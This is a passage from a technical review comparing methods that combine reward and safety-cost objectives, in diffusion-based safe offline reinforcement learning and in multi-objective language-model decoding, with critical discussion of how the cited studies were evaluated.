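Both methods keep their average cost within the limit on all six tasks. TORA gets a higher reward on the three running tasks, and on DroneRun its reward is double that of OASIS, with no measured cost. On BallCircle the rewards are equal, but TORA's cost is twice as high. On the other two circling tasks, OASIS gets the higher reward, nearly twice TORA's on CarCircle and almost four times TORA's on DroneCircle, where its cost is also lower. Averaged over the six tasks, the reward is 0.46 for TORA and 0.55 for OASIS.

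TORA's most worrying result is on DroneCircle. FISOR, another safe method in the comparison, earned a reward of 0.49 there at a cost of 0.02, so much better behaviour was possible. TORA's weights always sum to one, so putting more weight on cost means putting less on reward, which probably contributed to the poor result. The plans the drone needed may also have been rare in the data, in which case different weights would help much less.

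The averages also hide differences between seeds. TORA's cost on BallRun is 0.92 with a spread of 0.22. If that is the standard deviation across the three seeds, at least one seed must have exceeded the limit of 1, because three numbers that average 0.92 can't vary that much if none is above 1. The same reasoning applies to OASIS on DroneRun (0.79 with a spread of 0.54) and CarCircle (0.89 with 0.59), so TORA is steadier on this measure.

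The way Li and colleagues picked the weights is a bigger problem for the comparison. They ran weight pairs from across the range in the environment and, for each task, kept the pair with the highest reward among those that met the cost limit. For DroneRun, the weights were 0.1 on reward and 0.9 on cost. This is simpler than updating a Lagrange multiplier, as they say, but it amounts to tuning on the test. Measured costs are noisy, so a search over many settings tends to find one that was merely lucky. Suppose ten settings all have a true cost 5% above the limit, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10% of the limit. The chance that at least one appears safe is about 97%. Picking the weights on one set of episodes and reporting results on fresh ones would remove this bias.

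The search also undercuts the reason for learning offline. Finding the best safe weighting means running some unsafe ones, which is harmless in a simulator but could be dangerous in a warehouse with forklifts. OASIS takes its targets from the limit and the recorded data, though it may have benefited from other tuning. The two methods may also have learned from different records, which is another reason not to read too much into their ranking. The reward of 0.13 for OASIS on DroneRun equals the one that Yao and colleagues obtained with tempting data, whereas Li and colleagues name only the general DSRL dataset for their own training.

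On these tasks, planners can be mixed to meet a limit on average, but the results don't show that a user could pick the mixing weight beforehand and expect the limit to hold.

Li and colleagues list limitations of TORA besides highly random environments. It handles discrete actions poorly and assumes clean, reliable data, so noisy or tampered demonstrations can make the robot's actions deviate from the intended policy. They also warn that anyone who can adjust the weights can misuse TORA by reducing the weight on safety.

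### Adding value estimates instead of plans

*LEVER* (Vitenko, Ibrahim and Amer-Yahia, 2026) reuses separately trained policies by combining their value estimates instead of mixing diffusion planners. The value $Q_i(s,a)$ estimates the total reward for objective $i$ if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows policy $i$. The method takes a weighted sum of these estimates for each action and picks the action with the highest total.

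Mixing works if only the immediate reward matters. In simple deterministic grid worlds, the combined policies matched policies trained from scratch and sometimes beat them. Performance fell when good behaviour required planning ahead. For example, one policy might be trained to reach an exit and another to collect gold. The exit policy's estimate for a step to the left is based on the agent then going to the exit, while the gold policy's estimate is based on it going to the gold. Adding the two estimates counts the rewards from both futures, although the agent can have only one. TORA avoids this mistake within the length of a plan, because both planners assess the same sequence of future states.

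Data coverage also limits mixing. Vitenko and colleagues combine values only for state-action pairs that appear in the stored records of every selected policy, since no later step can recover a missing transition. For one type of deep network, they instead take the action to which any single policy assigns the highest value. This would be a poor rule for safety because a speed policy with large enough values would always determine the action, however dangerous it was.

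### Mixing whole robot policies

In robotics, *Compose Your Policies!* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds scores in the same way, but to combine complete robot policies that were all trained to do the same task. The method, General Policy Composition, might combine a policy that sees camera images with one that sees three-dimensional point clouds, or a small policy with a vision-language-action model, which also takes written instructions. Each policy generates a short chunk of actions by denoising, and the sampler adds the policies' scores with weights that sum to one.

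Averaging the two policies' scores is justified because both estimate the same true score but make different errors, which can offset each other. If one estimate is too high by 2 and the other too low by 1, a weighted average with one third on the first has no error. Cao and colleagues prove that the best weighted average is never less accurate than the better of the two estimates, and is usually more accurate. They also show that smaller errors at each step lower an upper bound on the error in the finished actions. This argument doesn't apply to a reward planner and a cost planner. Their scores differ because their goals differ, so there is no shared true score for the average to approach.

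Mixing the policies still improved results. On six simulated two-armed tasks, the image policy succeeded 46% of the time, the point-cloud policy 65% and the mixture 70%. The gain was largest when both policies were already reasonably good. In a task of placing an empty cup, the separate policies succeeded 42% and 62% of the time, and the mixture succeeded 86% of the time with a weight of 0.4 on the image policy. Mixing lowered the success rate when one policy was useless. In a hammering task, the image policy never succeeded and the point-cloud policy succeeded 76% of the time, but giving the image policy a weight of 0.1 cut this to 61%. The best weight varied from task to task.

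Cao and colleagues chose the weights much as Li and colleagues did, by testing settings in steps of 0.1 and keeping the one with the highest success rate. For a policy that succeeds 70% of the time, the measured rate has a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points across batches of 100 trials. If nine settings were equally good and their errors independent, the highest measured rate would overstate the true one by nearly 7 points on average. This could account for many of the average gains, but not the 24-point gain on the cup task. The mixture also did better in a small test on a real robot, placing bottles successfully in 13 of 20 attempts, compared with 7 and 11 for the two policies it combined.

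Two other schemes recompute the weights at every denoising step, one meant as a logical AND and the other as a logical OR. For two weak policies, with average success rates of 39% and 30%, the ordinary weighted sum reached 41%, the AND version 65% and the OR version 64%. AND and OR should favour rather different actions, so these large, nearly identical gains suggest another cause, perhaps a sampler feature that both versions share.

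*CFG-Policy* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mixes a policy that explores with one that exploits what it has learned, and uses the mixture in two ways. In the first, the agent learns by trial and error, and the mixture only collects experience. A frozen policy trained to seek novelty keeps the behaviour varied while a second policy learns from the task reward. At evaluation the second policy runs alone. Average returns rose on all five MuJoCo robots with both learning algorithms, for example from 5,020 to 6,218 on HalfCheetah with one of them. This is evidence that the mixture gathers better training data, but it is only weak evidence of how well a mixture performs in use.

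The second use does run the mixture. Ding and colleagues freeze a pretrained robot policy, copy the part that generates actions, and train only the copy with reinforcement learning while the combined policy acts. With one pretrained model, the success rate at picking up and adjusting a bottle was 98.44%, compared with 82.81% for fine-tuning the policy directly. With another, it was 92.19% compared with 89.06%, a difference of two successes in 64 test scenes. The copy learns from the mixture's results, so it can adapt to the frozen policy. This makes the experiment closer to joint training than to mixing separately trained models such as TORA's planners, which cannot adapt to each other in this way.

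In a side experiment relevant to TORA's design, they averaged the finished actions of the exploring and exploiting policies on HalfCheetah instead of mixing predictions during denoising. The original policy had a return of 11,166. Giving the exploring policy a 2% weight in the average lowered the return to 10,642, and a 20% weight lowered it to 4,078. Averaging finished outputs can produce something that neither policy would produce alone. For example, if one plan passes a pillar on the left and another passes it on the right, their average hits the pillar. Mixing during denoising lets both policies influence which side the final plan takes.

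Neither General Policy Composition nor CFG-Policy measures safety cost. The manipulation tests count successes, and the MuJoCo tests add up reward. A robot arm that knocks over a glass while placing a cup still succeeds if the cup ends up in the right place. A mixture could therefore succeed more often while doing more damage, and neither set of results helps predict whether it would stay within a cost limit.

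### The price of running several generators

Computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of models in the mixture. Cao and colleagues timed one pair of policies, which took 0.09 and 0.06 seconds per chunk of actions when run alone and 0.13 seconds together. Testing nine weights with 200 simulated trials each took about two and a half hours, which they reduced to about one hour by testing only weights that favour the stronger policy. They put fine-tuning at more than five hours, even for a smaller model.

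The overhead can be much lower if the generators are a small part of the system. CFG-Policy increased the time for 1,000 training steps on HalfCheetah by 21% with one algorithm and 6% with the other, and memory use by 14% and 4%. For the large pretrained robot policies, Ding and colleagues run the vision and language network once and duplicate only the part that generates actions. TORA's planners all start as copies of one reference model, so they could probably share some layers too, but only if fine-tuning left those layers unchanged.

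*Factored Diffusion Policies* (2026) replaces the separate networks with a single one, so there is no need to store a network for each condition. During training, the researchers randomly hide individual conditions from the network so that it learns to predict scores for each condition separately, and they can then add the scores at run time. However, adding a condition the network has never seen would presumably mean retraining it, and avoiding retraining was the strongest reason for keeping the objectives separate.

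## Can separate reward and cost predictors steer a single planner?

A single planner can account for both reward and cost if gradients from separate predictors steer its denoising steps. Researchers have had reasonable success with reward predictors. Cost predictors are harder to use because keeping a plan's cost under a limit requires a fairly accurate estimate of that cost long before denoising is finished.

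### Guidance from outside and inside the generator

Classifier guidance is an application of Bayes' rule. If $\tau_t$ is a noisy plan and $y$ is a property that the finished plan should have, then $p(\tau_t\mid y)$ is proportional to $p(\tau_t)\,p(y\mid\tau_t)$. Taking the gradient of the logarithm gives the score that the sampler needs, here with an adjustable weight $\lambda$ on the second term:

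$$\nabla\log p(\tau_t) + \lambda\,\nabla\log p(y\mid\tau_t).$$

The generator supplies the first term and a separately trained predictor supplies the second. Setting $\lambda=1$ gives Bayes' rule, and a larger value pushes the plan harder towards the property. With a reward model $R$ and a cost model $C$ as predictors, the second term becomes $\lambda_r\nabla R(\tau_t)-\lambda_c\nabla C(\tau_t)$.

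Classifier-free guidance gets the second term from the generator itself, by extrapolating from its score for plans in general through its score for plans that meet a condition, such as a cost limit $l$:

$$(1+w)\,s(\tau_t,l) - w\,s(\tau_t,\varnothing),$$

where $\varnothing$ stands for no condition. By Bayes' rule, the difference between the two scores is $\nabla\log p(l\mid\tau_t)$, so the generator contains a classifier of its own and $w$ amplifies it. Suppose the score for one coordinate of the robot's position is 0.2 without a limit and 0.5 with one. At $w=1$ the sampler uses 0.8, which moves the plan further in the direction that the limit favours. The drawback is that the condition has to be part of the generator's training, so a new kind of safety cost means a new generator.

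### Switching between reward and cost

Janner, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, introduced reward-guided diffusion planning with a system called Diffuser. They train a generator on recorded states and actions, and a separate network $J$ to predict the total reward of a noisy plan. At each denoising step the generator proposes a mean $\mu$ for the slightly cleaner plan, and the sampler draws that plan from

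$$\mathcal{N}(\mu + \alpha\,\Sigma\,\nabla J(\mu),\ \Sigma),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the noise variance of the step and $\alpha$ is the guidance weight. The sampler also resets the first state of the plan to the robot's actual state. Once the plan is clean, the robot carries out the first action and plans again. The shift is proportional to $\Sigma$, which is largest in the early steps. For a gradient of a given size, the predictor therefore has the most influence when the plan is mostly noise and hardest to judge.

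The sampler pursues several aims at once by adding their gradients. Janner and colleagues tried this with their planner, Diffuser, on block-stacking tasks. One function pulled the plan towards the requested arrangement, and another kept the robot's gripper in contact with the block. Diffuser scored 46 and 59 out of 100 on two such tasks, while two earlier offline methods scored 0 on both. However, the two functions serve the same goal, so the test doesn't show what happens when objectives conflict. With one learned reward predictor, Diffuser averaged 77.5 on nine datasets of simulated running robots, close to the best rival's 78.9. *Flexible Locomotion Learning with Diffusion Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a method that lets the user set the weight of each of several rewards at deployment. Each reward can be a formula or a neural network.

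Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Real-Time Budget Constraints*, added a cost limit that the user sets at run time, which they call the budget. Their method, TREBI, aims for a distribution that removes every plan over the budget $b$ and favours high reward among the rest:

$$q(\tau)\propto\begin{cases}p_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\,e^{\alpha R(\tau)} & \text{if } C(\tau)\le b,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

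This limit applies to each plan, so it is stricter than a limit on the average. It can be met only if the data contain enough safe behaviour. If the KL divergence from the recorded behaviour may be at most $\epsilon$, at least a fraction $e^{-\epsilon}$ of that behaviour must be within the budget, which is 13.5% for $\epsilon=2$.

A sampler can't follow the gradient of a probability that drops abruptly to zero, so TREBI instead subtracts a penalty from the reward, equal to $n$ times the amount by which the predicted cost exceeds the budget. The guidance is $\alpha\nabla R$ when the noisy plan's predicted cost is within the budget and $\alpha(\nabla R - n\nabla C)$ when it is above, with $n$ set to 100 or 1,000 depending on the task. TREBI also updates the budget as the robot incurs cost. Ignoring discounting, a robot with a budget of 10 that has incurred a cost of 4 plans the rest of its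 trip under a budget of 6.

Raising $n$ moves the penalty closer to a strict limit. On a pendulum task, raising it at first improved both reward and safety, but both got worse at $n = 10{,}000$. Lin and colleagues attribute the decline to a loss of smoothness, since guided denoising relies on the guiding function changing gradually.

TREBI was also tested for ten days on a commercial advertising platform, where it set bids for a sample of 29,660 advertisers. The constraint was each advertiser's target return on investment, which could change daily. TREBI missed the target in 14.69% of cases and raised the total amount that advertisers paid by 7.15% over a Lagrangian baseline, compared with 18.66% and 1.55% for the next best method. Its violation rate is still far from the zero violations that the theory guarantees for plans drawn from the ideal distribution, which the guided sampler only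 approximates.

### Building the limit into the planner

*Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the weakness of such methods to the cost predictor. TREBI's switch depends on the predicted cost of a plan that is still noisy. If the plan's final cost would be 12, the limit is 10, and the predictor estimates 9, the sampler follows the reward gradient alone. Chen and colleagues found that the correlation between predicted and true total cost was low on several DSRL tasks and varied a lot between them.

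Some of that error is unavoidable because a plan that is mostly noise could turn into many finished plans with different costs, and even a perfect predictor could only give their average. The noise must make the reward predictor less accurate too, but those mistakes are less serious because a poor reward gradient gives up some reward, while a poor cost estimate can let the plan exceed the cost limit.

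Chen and colleagues' own method, Safe Decoupled Guidance Diffusion (SDGD), has essentially the same ideal distribution as TREBI but samples from it differently. They argue that the cost limit determines which plans are allowed and reward only ranks those plans, so the two shouldn't enter the sampler in the same way. An allowed-or-forbidden rule has no useful gradient because it is flat everywhere except at the boundary, where it jumps. Reward changes gradually, so it suits gradient guidance much better.

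SDGD therefore builds the limit into the generator and leaves only the reward as a separate predictor. Chen and colleagues compute the total cost of each recorded trajectory and use it to teach the generator what plans within a given limit look like. The sampler then uses

$$(1+w)\,s(\tau_t,l) - w\,s(\tau_t,\varnothing) + \lambda_r\nabla R(\tau_t).$$

The first two terms are classifier-free guidance on the limit, and the last is classifier guidance on the reward. The user can change $l$ between trips or during one. This design gives up some modularity for a more reliable limit, since the reward model can still be replaced but the cost is now built into the generator.

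### How reward guidance raises cost

The reward gradient can still pull the plan out of the safe region even when the cost limit is built into the planner. In recorded data, the trajectories with the highest reward often also have the highest cost. A reward predictor trained on warehouse trips would learn to associate crossing the loading bay with high reward, and its gradient would steer plans towards the bay. Whenever the reward and cost gradients point in broadly similar directions (a positive dot product), following the reward gradient also raises the cost. Chen and colleagues call this reward-induced cost drift.

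They reduce it by changing the targets on which the reward predictor trains. The robot carries out only the first $f$ steps of a plan before it replans, so a cost in those steps is final, while later planning may still avoid one further ahead. Let $h_f(\tau)$ be 1 if a recorded trajectory incurs any cost in its first $f$ steps and 0 if it doesn't. The new target is

$$\hat R(\tau) = R(\tau) + r_{\text{us}}\,h_f(\tau),$$

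where $r_{\text{us}}$ is a negative number large enough in size to rank every trajectory with an early cost below every trajectory without one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and a plan has 32 steps, with no discounting, the penalty has to exceed 32. The predictor's gradient then points away from early costs, even where they used to come with a high reward.

Without relabelling, stronger reward guidance raised the reward but pushed the cost over the limit. Relabelling kept the cost within the limit, and larger values of $f$ made the planner more cautious. The supporting proof shows only that relabelling lowers the cost relative to ordinary reward guidance, not that the cost falls below the limit. It assumes that moving away from early costs also tends to lower total cost, and it relies on an approximation for small changes, which is hard to reconcile with a penalty chosen to be very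 large.

Relabelling is also imprecise. A generous limit may allow a small early cost, but the predictor treats that cost like a severe one. A robot moving too fast to brake gets no penalty if the collision comes just after step $f$. Because the reward predictor's targets now contain information about cost, it is no longer a pure reward model. Engineers can change the limit without retraining, but if they redefine the cost, they have to retrain both the predictor and the generator.

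### Results under one strict limit

Chen and colleagues tested SDGD on 38 DSRL tasks with a cost limit of 10, at or below the benchmark's usual limits. They averaged each result over three random seeds, with 20 episodes per seed. SDGD met the limit on 36 tasks, compared with 27 for FISOR and 15 for TREBI, and had the highest reward of any safe method on 21 tasks. Its average reward over all tasks was 0.33, only slightly below FISOR's 0.35.

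In the two failures, SDGD's cost was 2.74 times the limit on PointCircle1 and 4.56 times the limit on DroneCircle, where its reward was also below zero. As in the TORA comparison, FISOR stayed safe on DroneCircle and earned far more reward. On seven other tasks, SDGD's average cost was between 0.90 and 0.98 of the limit, so a fair share of individual episodes probably exceeded it. SDGD met the limit on Walker2dVel but made a poor trade-off, with a reward of 0.09 at a cost of 0.98. A method that switches between several trained policies had a reward of 0.80 at a cost of 0.01 on the same task.

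To test whether the roles of the two kinds of guidance matter, the researchers swapped them, conditioning the generator on reward and using a separate predictor for cost. The swapped version exceeded the cost limit on all five tasks they tried.

| Task | Reward, swapped | Reward, SDGD | Cost, swapped | Cost, SDGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopperVel | 0.18 | 0.63 | 1.92 | 0.34 |
| CarButton1 | 0.06 | −0.04 | 2.01 | 0.63 |
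| CarButton2 | 0.02 | −0.05 | 1.11 | 0.62 |
| CarRun | 2.18 | 0.97 | 3.84 | 0.03 |
| DroneRun | 0.77 | 0.35 | 9.38 | 0.58 |

HopperVel supports the paper's argument best, because the swapped version did worse than SDGD on both reward and cost. On the other four tasks, the swapped version earned more reward than SDGD, so part of the difference could come from putting too little weight on cost. A stronger cost gradient might have brought some of those tasks under the limit, with some loss of reward.

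The guidance strengths matter a lot even in SDGD. The researchers tried 16 combinations on MetaDrive's driving tasks, and 15 of them met the limit. The table gives the results for the weakest and strongest reward guidance.

| Cost guidance $w$ | Weakest reward guidance: reward | Weakest reward guidance: cost | Reward weight 0.08: reward | Reward weight 0.08: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.51 | 1.84 |
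| 2 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| 8 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.21 |

At a reward weight of 0.08, the cost ranges from 1.84 to 0.21 depending on $w$, although the requested limit never changes. This is because $w$ has to offset the pull of the reward gradient and any errors in the generator. In theory, $w$ shouldn't matter for finished plans, since each plan is either within the limit or not, and raising a probability of 0 or 1 to a higher power leaves it unchanged. In the bottom row, where $w=8$, increasing the reward weight lowers the reward from 0.41 to 0.31, presumably because the two strong guidance terms conflict and make the plan worse.

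SDGD also adapted to changing cost limits without retraining. When the researchers raised the limit from 1 to 3 and then to 10 within an episode, SDGD kept its cost below the current limit and earned more reward as the limit loosened. Its speed is a practical obstacle, because it makes only 2.1 decisions per second on an NVIDIA A6000 graphics processor. That is about twice as many as TREBI, but still slow for a vehicle that shares a floor with forklifts.

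### Putting the weights into the training loss

FISOR avoids scoring noisy plans altogether. Its designers, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, set a hard constraint, with no violation allowed in any state. For each state $s$, FISOR first estimates the worst violation ahead if the robot behaves as safely as possible:

$$V_h^*(s)=\min_\pi\max_t h(s_t),$$

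where $h$ is positive in states that violate the constraint. If the value is positive, a violation is unavoidable. A robot racing towards a shelf may be in such a state although it hasn't hit anything yet. If the value is zero or negative, at least one safe course remains.

The usual estimate of total future cost works less well here. It can't fall below zero, so a safe state's value must be exactly zero, and a small error makes the state look unsafe. When Zheng and colleagues used total cost instead, the reward on CarRun fell from 0.73 to −0.33.

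FISOR then gives each recorded action a weight. In states where the robot can still avoid a violation, actions that would make one unavoidable get zero weight. The weights of the other actions grow exponentially with their reward advantage, which is how much more reward an action should bring than the robot could otherwise expect in that state. In states where a violation is already unavoidable, FISOR ignores reward and gives higher weights to actions that make the violation smaller. Without this second rule, the cost on CarButton1 rose from 0.26 to 4.61.

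The diffusion model trains on the recorded actions, and its denoising loss for each action is multiplied by the weight $w(s,a)$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w(s,a)\,\lVert z - z_\theta(a_t,s,t)\rVert^2\big],$$

where $z$ is the added noise and $z_\theta$ is the model's prediction of it. A weight of 3 has the same effect as including the action three times in the dataset. A diffusion model learns the distribution of its training data, so it learns the reweighted distribution directly, and the sampler needs no gradient from a predictor. As an extra precaution, FISOR draws 16 candidate actions at run time and takes the one with the smallest estimated violation.

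FISOR combines reward and safety during training instead of at sampling time. The two estimates remain separate, so changing the balance requires retraining only the diffusion model, but the user can't change it during a trip. The zero-violation requirement also leaves no cost budget to adjust, and it can reduce reward. Across eight tasks with ball, car, drone and ant agents, FISOR's average reward was 0.39, compared with 0.56 for TREBI, although TREBI's average cost was well over the limit.

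In Zheng and colleagues' tests, FISOR was safe on all 26 tasks, with a cost limit of 10 or 5 depending on the task group. In Chen and colleagues' SDGD comparison, it was safe on only 27 of 38. Nine of the 11 failures were on tasks that Zheng and colleagues had not tested. The other two were on CarGoal1 and CarPush1, where both studies used a limit of 10. FISOR's costs on these tasks were 0.83 and 0.28 in Zheng and colleagues' tests but 1.31 and 1.75 in Chen and colleagues' comparison. TREBI's scores on both tasks are identical in the two studies, so Chen and colleagues probably reused TREBI's results and reran FISOR with different settings or training runs.

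The SDGD and TORA results can't go into one table either, although both cover the same six ball, car and drone tasks. The two studies report different costs for FISOR on DroneCircle, and TORA's weights come from a separate search in each task's test environment. Even identical behaviour can get different scores under different protocols. A run with a cost of 8 is safe under a limit of 10, where it scores 0.8, but unsafe under a limit of 5, where it scores 1.6.

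### Training the predictor before the planner

Chen and Fleming (2025), in *Modular Diffusion Policy Training*, studied whether a predictor has to train alongside the generator it guides. Some methods train both at once, so early in training the generator follows a predictor that hasn't learned much. In offline learning the predictor depends only on recorded data, so Chen and Fleming trained it first, froze it, then trained the generator under its guidance. Across 12 comparisons on two simulated robots, the change in peak score ranged from a loss of 0.3% to a gain of 11.9%. They left out one type of dataset, on which the method performed much worse with the same settings.

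Their swapping experiments are more relevant to combining models at sampling time. When they replaced the predictor during sampling with a copy trained from a different random seed, the median variance of the scores fell by 30% and its interquartile range by 86%, though average reward didn't improve significantly. They also paired the predictor from one algorithm with the generator from another, and this hybrid scored 0.82, compared with 0.83 for the better of the two original systems. *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (2025) likewise pairs an existing generator with an existing value function. It searches for good actions during sampling, so it doesn't need a predictor trained on noisy actions, as exact guidance would, and it performs competitively with the best trained methods.

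Neither study included a safety cost, and their results may not carry over to one. Chen and Fleming argue that a separately trained predictor helps if its gradient points within 90 degrees of the ideal direction and the steps are small. That may well be enough for reward, since every step in roughly the right direction is an improvement. But meeting a cost limit also requires a way to tell when the cost has fallen far enough, which a correct direction doesn't provide.

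Chen and Fleming also restrict their method to predictors that score single actions. In their experiments, predictors of a whole trajectory's reward, like the one in Diffuser, trained poorly, and training them first brought little benefit. Chen and Fleming suggest that the total reward of a long trajectory is too noisy to learn from. SDGD's designers saw a similar problem with total cost, so much of the difficulty may come from judging a long plan all at once, whether the predictor scores reward or cost.

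## How are separate objectives combined while a language model writes?

Language models combine objectives one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the prompt and the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary (around 30,000 in many models), adds one to the text, and repeats until it adds the token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A partial answer is easier to work with than a half-denoised plan because it contains no noise and the model provides an actual probability for each next token. But its reward or cost is still hard to judge early because the answer can still turn out well or badly.

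### Mixing the models' predictions

In multi-objective decoding (MOD), Shi and colleagues run several fine-tuned language models side by side and combine their predictions for each token. The target is the KL-regularised optimum, which is the weighted product of the models when the weights sum to one. Each model's probability for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is itself a product over tokens, so the target's logarithm is a sum over tokens and models:

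$$\log P^*(y\mid x) = \sum_t \sum_i w_i \log P_i(y_t\mid x, y_{<t}) - \log Z(x).$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is the text before it, and $Z(x)$ is the same for every answer to the prompt. MOD computes the inner sum for every token in the vocabulary and writes the token with the highest total. (The best token at each position doesn't always lead to the best whole answer, so this is an approximation.)

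Suppose someone asks a language model how to get into a locked car, and the reply can start with one of only three words. "Slide" begins instructions for sliding a wire past the window, "Call" begins advice to call a locksmith, and "Sorry" begins a refusal.

| First word | Helpful model | Harmless model | Weighted log-probability, equal weights | Weighted log-probability, 0.8 on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
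| Slide | 0.60 | 0.05 | −1.75 | −1.01 |
| Call | 0.30 | 0.45 | −1.00 | −1.12 |
| Sorry | 0.10 | 0.50 | −1.50 | −1.98 |

With equal weights, MOD writes "Call", although neither model ranks it first. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, it writes "Slide"; the switch happens at about 0.76. Because MOD always picks the top token, a small change in the weights often has no effect on an answer, but it can also change an early word and therefore the rest of the answer. The average over many prompts changes more smoothly.

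Shi and colleagues prove that, among all answers whose weighted reward reaches a certain threshold, the whole answer with the highest weighted total is the one with the highest probability under the reference model. This threshold is not a cost limit. The weights determine the threshold, so the user doesn't choose it, and it applies to the weighted sum, so a very helpful answer can reach it despite being harmful.

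### Averaging the parameters instead

MOD's main rival is rewarded soups, a method that Ramé and colleagues published in 2023. It averages the parameters of the single-objective models, the shortcut that Cheng and colleagues tried on image generators, and the user can still set the weights later:

$$\theta(w) = \sum_i w_i\,\theta_i.$$

Only the merged network runs, so generating text takes no more compute than with an ordinary model. The models being merged must all have the same architecture and starting parameters.

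If the fine-tuned models differ only in their last layer, and that layer is linear, averaging their parameters gives exactly the same result as MOD. If they differ in other layers, the two methods can give different results. Shi and colleagues give the example of attention layers, which multiply two matrices together. Reversing the signs of both matrices leaves their product, and therefore the model's text, unchanged. Yet averaging the reversed model equally with the original would set both matrices to zero. Fine-tuning from a shared start is unlikely to produce anything this extreme, but the example shows that averaging can work badly even when two models behave identically.

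They compared the two methods on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations in which people chose between pairs of answers. They fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, one each for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. With equal weights, MOD's overall reward was 12.8% higher than the merged model's. That percentage means little, because a reward model trained on comparisons determines only the differences between scores, so their zero point is arbitrary. MOD's better trade-off curve for every pair of objectives is more informative.

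Joint training was a stronger baseline. MOD did worse than models retrained for each weighting when the objectives were harmlessness and humour. It also did slightly worse than a joint version of DPO on pairs of answers that people had compared for quality and for safety. On a summarisation task, MOD generally did better than the retrained models, but those models used settings chosen for a single objective and might have improved with tuning.

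Another test mixed three models from the Tülu 2 family: a coding model with 7 billion parameters and two models with 13 billion, one tuned for safety and one for general user preferences. With weights of 0.75 on coding, 0.1 on safety and 0.15 on general preferences, the mixture scored higher than the coding model alone on a programming test (45.1 against 41.7) and in mathematics (44 against 33), and its toxicity score was lower (0.58 against 5). Each of the larger models alone did better in mathematics than the mixture. With equal weights, the mixture's programming score dropped to 22.0, below that of any of the three models alone.

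### Looking ahead with separate scorers

The alternative to mixing generators is to freeze one language model and let reward models rank its candidate tokens. Huang, Sengupta and colleagues (2024), in *DeAL*, treat writing as a search. At each position DeAL takes the $k$ most likely tokens, lets the language model continue each of them for another $l$ tokens, and computes

$$c(y_t) = \log P(y_{1:t}\mid x) + \lambda\,h(y_{1:t+l}, x),$$

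where $h$ is the reward model's score for the longer draft. It keeps the token with the highest total, discards the continuations and moves on to the next position. With two objectives, $h$ is a weighted sum of two models' scores.

Lookahead is necessary because reward models usually learn from pairs of finished answers. An answer that begins "There are several ways to forge a signature" might go on to give instructions or to explain how banks detect forgeries. A reward model that receives only these words scores them as though the answer ended there, although few answers in its training data break off like this. Lookahead adds one short continuation to each candidate before the reward model scores it.

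Huang and colleagues trained two scorers with 125 million parameters each, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, on separate parts of HH-RLHF. They used the scorers to steer MPT-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters. People then judged its answers to HarmfulQ, a set of malicious questions, and to two test sets from HH-RLHF. The table gives the share of answers that they judged harmless or helpful.

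| Weight on harmlessness | Weight on helpfulness | Harmless, HarmfulQ | Harmless, HH-RLHF | Helpful, HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| Single scorer trained on both | – | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The weights control the trade-off as intended, but a single scorer trained on both kinds of data did better than every mixture of separate scorers. The mixtures matched its helpfulness only when more than half of the answers to malicious questions were harmful. The single scorer was trained on more data, which may matter a lot for such a small network. Most of the shares are also multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests that each test used only about 30 prompts, so a difference of 0.10 could be three answers.

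The DeAL paper also compares steering with fine-tuning, using the same reward model for both and a smaller language model, Dolly-v2-3B. Steering with DeAL made 83% of answers to malicious questions harmless and 53% of ordinary answers helpful. Fine-tuning made 80% harmless and 70% helpful, and doing both made 93% harmless and 70% helpful. Steering therefore worked well as an addition to fine-tuning, but it was a poor substitute for it on helpfulness.

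DeAL slows down generation. In a test where sentences had to contain certain keywords, it evaluated 10 candidates with 32 tokens of lookahead each, or 320 extra tokens for every token written.

### Scoring unfinished text

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, remove the lookahead by training a scorer that rates each token as it comes. Their autoregressive reward model is an ordinary language model whose log-probabilities serve as rewards:

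$$r(x,y) = \sum_t \log \pi_r(y_t\mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Training still uses pairs of finished answers, with a loss like DPO's but without the reference model. Nobody labels individual tokens, so the network has to divide each answer's total score among them. In one example, a harmlessness scorer gave high values to "respect" and "kind" and low ones to "ignore" and "cruel".

To write the next token with several scorers, GenARM samples from

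$$P(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) \;\propto\; P_{\text{base}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\prod_i \pi_i(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})^{\alpha_i/\beta},$$

where $P_{\text{base}}$ is the frozen language model, $\pi_i$ is the scorer for objective $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is its weight. The arithmetic is the same as in MOD, but the frozen model supplies the language and the scorers supply only preferences. In one test a scorer with 7 billion parameters steered a model with 70 billion. It recovered more than 70% of the improvement that fine-tuning the large model itself would have brought.

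Xu and colleagues prove that log-probabilities can represent any reward function over whole answers, up to a constant for each prompt. The proof doesn't show that multiplying the distributions token by token gives the right distribution over whole answers.

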